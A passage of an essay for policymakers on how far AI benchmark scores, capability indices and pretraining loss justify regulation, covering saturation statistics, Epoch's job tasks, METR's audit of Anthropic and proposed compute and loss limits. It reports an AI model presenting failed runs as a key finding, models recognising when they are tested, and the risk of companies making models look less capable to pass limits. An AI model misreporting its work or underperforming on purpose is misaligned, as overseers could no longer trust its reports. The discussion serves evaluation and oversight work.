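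| Scaffold: CORE-Agent to Claude Code, with Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 36 |
| Grading: corrected by hand, with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code | 78% | 95.5% | 17.5 |

The newer model accounts for just over a quarter of the rise, the new scaffold for about half, and corrected grading for the rest. The last 53 points came within about a week, without any new model. On a chart of scores by date, this would look like a sudden leap in AI ability. Clark's essay doesn't mention the new scaffold or the corrected grading, though the leaderboard, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, mentions both.

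The new scaffold alone doesn't explain the 36-point gain, though. Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the original scaffold. Opus 4.5 gained so much because it could make use of the new scaffold.

A later audit also supports the high scores. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as results left in a file the agent could read. They corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones. On the revised 39-task test, the original scaffold reached 82.1% with Opus 4.5 and 100% with Opus 4.6. The near-perfect scores therefore do not depend on Claude Code or on the shortcuts. The scaffold still matters for some models, since GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the original scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's.

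Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the ability is useful to people. They had participants reproduce results from 20 papers, with or without an AI agent, and those with an agent took less than half as long. The true time saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found 29 of them highly saturated. They take the highest score reached so far as a benchmark's ceiling, and their index of saturation is

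$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the first and fifth models. *R* is the gap between them divided by its standard error, the amount by which chance would typically shift it. When the gap is small compared with chance, *R* is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation.

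The result depends heavily on *n*, the number of questions, which ranges from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands across the 60 benchmarks. The index uses √*n* as the "effective" sample size to keep the largest benchmarks from dominating.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 94% and the fifth scores 90%. The effective sample size is about 22, so the standard error is about 8 points and *R*, the gap divided by the standard error, is about 0.49. The index is then 0.78, which is high saturation. If all 500 questions count, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, *R* rises to 2.34 and the index drops to 0.004, which is very low saturation. A gap of 2.34 standard errors is statistically significant by the usual 95% standard.

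Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own data. When they counted every question, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their ranking by saturation changed little. The study is therefore good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but much weaker evidence that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated, because that figure depends on the square root.

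The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. The abstract describes this as saturation increasing with age, but the trend was not statistically significant. Only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their test questions private, which is too few to support the study's finding that doing so did not prevent saturation.

The index can also be high when AI has not mastered the task. If the five best models all scored about 20%, the index could be close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better kind of model could end it.

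### Why time to saturation is a poor speedometer

The AI Index and Clark both treat short-lived benchmarks as a sign of fast progress, although a benchmark's lifespan also depends on how hard it was at launch. Some percentage points are harder to gain than others. A rise from 50% to 60% may come from solving questions of medium difficulty, while a rise from 89% to 99% requires solving the hardest ones, including any with faulty answer keys. Scores on a single test therefore often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when underlying ability grows steadily.

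A capability index tries to correct for both problems. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model each score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

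Researchers can compare an early model with a recent one, even if the two never took the same test, as long as other models took both an old benchmark and a new one. Those models' scores show how much harder the new benchmark is.

The formula also shows how misleading time to saturation can be. If two benchmarks both have *α* equal to 1 and capability grows by two units a year, the benchmark that starts at 50% reaches 90% in about 13 months, while the one that starts at 2% takes about three years. Someone who saw only those two times might conclude that AI had improved nearly three times as fast on the first.

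Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the top score, 169. That is 19 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 14 months earlier, so the rapid rise has continued.

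The index is better evidence of how fast AI is progressing than a list of saturated tests, because it accounts for how hard each test is. But it does not correct for contamination, gaming, or training on benchmark-like tasks.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis's objection that measures of AI only approximate capability and lack equal units also applies to the capability index. Epoch's own work illustrates the gap between a high index score and the ability to do a job. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. GPT-6 Astra, which is tied for first on the index, was also roughly tied for first on these tasks, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and worst on those that needed broader judgement.

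The problem with units is mathematical. In the formula above, someone could replace every capability *C* with *c* = *e*^*C* and every difficulty *D* with *d* = *e*^*D*, and write the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + (d/c)^{\alpha_b}}$$

This version predicts the same scores. But capability that rises by one unit a year on the first scale multiplies by about 2.7 each year on the second. The same progress is therefore steady on one scale and exponential on the other, and the benchmark results cannot show which scale is right. A different scale could also make the acceleration Epoch reports since 2024 larger or smaller, or remove it.

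The models' order and release dates do not depend on the index's scale. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, the best open-weight model scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart conclude that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. A policymaker can use that figure without deciding how much a one-point difference on the index means.

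METR's time horizons have also doubled faster since 2024. Like Epoch's scores, they are not in equal units, but finding faster progress with two different methods makes a real acceleration more likely. The "twice as fast" figure still applies only to Epoch's scale.

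## Deciding what the scores justify in policy

An official who accepts that AI is improving quickly still has to decide whether a particular rule is worth making now. A rough calculation shows where benchmark scores enter that decision. Starting early is worthwhile if

$$p \times H \times e > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the ability in question arrives before a later rule would be ready, *H* is the harm it would then cause, *e* is the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and *C* is the cost of starting early.

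Suppose *p* is 20%, *H* is $10 billion, *e* is 30% and *C* is $200 million. The expected benefit is $600 million, so the government should start. If new benchmark results raise *p* to 40%, the benefit doubles. But if *e* were only 1%, the benefit would be at most $100 million even if the ability were certain to arrive. That is less than *C*, so no score could justify the rule.

Benchmarks mostly inform *p*, so the other terms need other evidence. Policies also differ in cost, so nobody can judge the claim that "policy must act" until the advocate names the policy. A duty to report incidents costs little, so even a small *p* may justify it, whereas a licensing scheme needs much stronger evidence.

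The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait.

### Construct validity

A score can inform policy only if the benchmark measures the ability the rule is about. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. For the rest, readers cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

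About half the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness but didn't define them clearly. Two "reasoning" benchmarks can therefore measure different things. The choice of questions can also narrow what a test measures. Exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on a mathematics benchmark that takes its questions from such an exam reveals little about arithmetic with harder numbers.

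The review is strong evidence that benchmark makers often fail to justify their claims, but weaker evidence about any particular score, because a poorly documented test can still measure what it is meant to measure.

### Testing one claim

Stanford HAI has published a guide to this problem for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). It recommends deciding what kind of thing a claim is about, stating the claim exactly, and then checking whether the evidence supports it. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that some developers cite as proof of graduate-level reasoning.

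Reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a criterion, which a tester can simply count. An official who hears that "this model reasons at graduate level" because of its GPQA score should therefore ask what connects the two. The guide divides that question into five types of validity:

- **Content:** GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, so it omits most kinds of graduate reasoning.
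- **Criterion:** its scores would have to agree with an established measure, such as real graduate exams.
- **Construct:** a model might choose the right option from memory or by elimination, without the reasoning that the claim describes.
- **External:** the ability would have to carry over to other settings, such as logic puzzles or philosophical arguments.
- **Consequential:** someone has to consider what happens if a hospital or ministry takes the claim at face value.

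Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Extending that claim to other scientific fields needs more evidence, and GPQA gives little support to the claim that a model can reason at a graduate level in general. They call their ratings subjective, so another team might rate these claims differently.

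A broad claim about AI progress can still be true even if benchmark scores don't support it, but officials may not need it. If they are worried that a model gives novices expert answers about biology, the narrower claim that it can answer such questions is already relevant. They would then need to know whether those answers help someone do something dangerous.

The human baseline also needs care. The guide reports that experts with doctorates score 65% on GPQA, while the AI Index uses 81.2%. The higher figure is for GPQA Diamond, a subset chosen partly because experts had answered its questions correctly.

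### When scores overstate ability

Epoch AI's study of its own staff's work shows how far a high score can be from a finished job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each model's work against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch concluded AI could "not yet" do its staff's jobs.

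Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Such a report can earn rubric points for its correct parts, but a reader who trusted its conclusion would be misled.

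The study covers one organisation and few tasks. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and now partly automates that work. If all tasks count equally, adding it back with a score of 100% would raise the average to only about 68%. Newer models have not changed the conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the employee standard.

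How much an AI's remaining mistakes matter depends on the policy. A labour ministry preparing for job losses should care whether AI can finish a task without help. A security agency has less reason to be reassured by a score of 65%, since a criminal can fix the remaining mistakes by hand.

### When scores understate ability

A saturated benchmark can't fully measure further gains. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in 2023, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4 had left little room for improvement, so the small increase isn't good evidence that progress was slow.

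Public scores also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's charts of three such models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

These models also affect estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public Claude models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. An official who relies on public leaderboards may therefore overestimate how useful today's products are and underestimate what the companies already have.

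### Benchmarks in law and official advice

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators can assess with indicators and benchmarks. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An annex lists benchmark results among the criteria the European Commission can use to classify a model, along with its size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and number of users.

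The Act allows the Commission to use benchmark performance to classify risk, but it names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. Salaudeen and colleagues write, less exactly, that the Act already uses benchmark performance this way. The Act's automatic test is based on computing power, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

That threshold is easier to apply than a benchmark, but it also becomes outdated. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need a ninth of that in two years and would fall below the threshold. The Commission can revise the threshold and supplement it with benchmarks.

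A fixed list of benchmarks would become less useful as models improved. Suppose a regulator had decided that any model scoring 95% on MMLU needed extra scrutiny. Because some of MMLU's questions are faulty, even a far more capable model would probably never have reached that score, and the regulator might have taken this as a sign of safety.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) at the Commission's own Joint Research Centre warned about this kind of false confidence. They reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking and found problems with construct validity, gaming and commercial incentives. They also criticised the habit of testing a model once, usually on text, when people use it in many other ways. In 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, gave a similar warning about fixed lists. A law can avoid part of the problem by stating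 which ability matters and leaving the choice of test to a body that reviews it regularly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses benchmark results to describe AI's progress, but warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. The report leaves policy recommendations to governments.

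It is hard to identify a government decision that a benchmark changed. Salaudeen and colleagues say that officials already make high-stakes decisions based on doubtful readings of scores, but they do not name a decision that would have been different without those readings. Their examples are a legal power to use benchmarks in Europe and officials' growing interest in evaluations in the United States. A convincing example would need a record of what officials planned before they saw the score and why they changed their plans.

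Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 over concerns about AI improving itself, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The delay comes close to a policy response, but a company made the decision, and Faisal does not trace it to any particular score.

### Pretraining loss

AI companies have begun to publish measurements that don't depend on benchmark questions. The simplest is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th piece of text, or token, that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

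$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity be used to compare companies and set shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

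OpenAI's figures suggest that pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

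The evidence for the acceleration comes from 13 models and a test set drawn from OpenAI's code. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Training on more code like OpenAI's could also lower the loss on this test without improving a model as much elsewhere.

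Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it misses everything that models learn through reinforcement learning. The figures that Faisal reports from his reply make the point:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
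|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss would also have been a poor guide to progress in the years before 2026. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, a period in which METR's time horizon grew from 4 minutes to about 6 hours.

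Each company measures loss on its own private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or compare the levels directly. The result also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of one in four. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. The second splits it into two equally predictable tokens, so its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI staff answered that regulators could adjust for the difference.

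A limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable, the opposite of what they want on a leaderboard. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, describes Kaplan's worry that a company could make a model's loss worse while barely reducing its real ability. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. He would add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

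Loss has a more basic weakness as evidence for policy. Pachocki admits he doesn't know which abilities will appear in the range he names. A regulator could use loss as a warning that new abilities are coming, but would still need other evidence to decide what to guard against.

### Anthropic's three measurements

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that relate more directly to whether people remain in control. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the underlying worry as a shift from AI that collaborates with researchers to AI that leads them. A company would still have some room to make itself look good on each figure.

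| Measurement | What it shows | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI research AI does | How far AI is building its own successor | Call work human-led because a person approved it |
| Oversight of AI agents | Whether people can see and stop what agents do | Count cursory or automatic checks as oversight |
| Allocation of computing power | Where the company puts its resources | Label a training run as general research |

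Anthropic considers computing power one of the easiest of these inputs to verify. An outside inspector can count chips, but deciding which tasks AI "led" takes judgement. Anthropic collects the data itself, though it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to what its own risk teams have.

Earlier figures from Anthropic show why that access matters. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey about how well its models could do research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

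### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study of research speed at Anthropic is the most detailed outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, reviewing internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

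Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

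The study provides stronger evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up than it does for the figure of two. Its findings apply to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to grade. A capability index also has no natural unit, and Anthropic could influence the result by tuning models to the benchmarks in its index or by choosing which data to show.

METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers to trust METR's judgement. METR did have the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full version, which would let lawmakers check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

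Access to private data also showed that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report were worded differently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was close to the company's central estimate but conveyed less of the uncertainty.

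That uncertainty matters when a threshold is supposed to trigger action. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Questions to ask about a benchmark claim

1. Which ability does the claim concern, and did the benchmark test that ability or something easier to grade?
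2. Who set the human baseline, and would an employer accept work at the score reported?
3. Can the best models still score noticeably higher, or has the test reached its ceiling?
4. Does the claim cover unreleased models?
5. Who ran the test, who can inspect the raw data, and what did the company withhold?
6. Would the company benefit from a higher score or from a lower one?
7. Which policy is the score supposed to justify, and what result would count against it?
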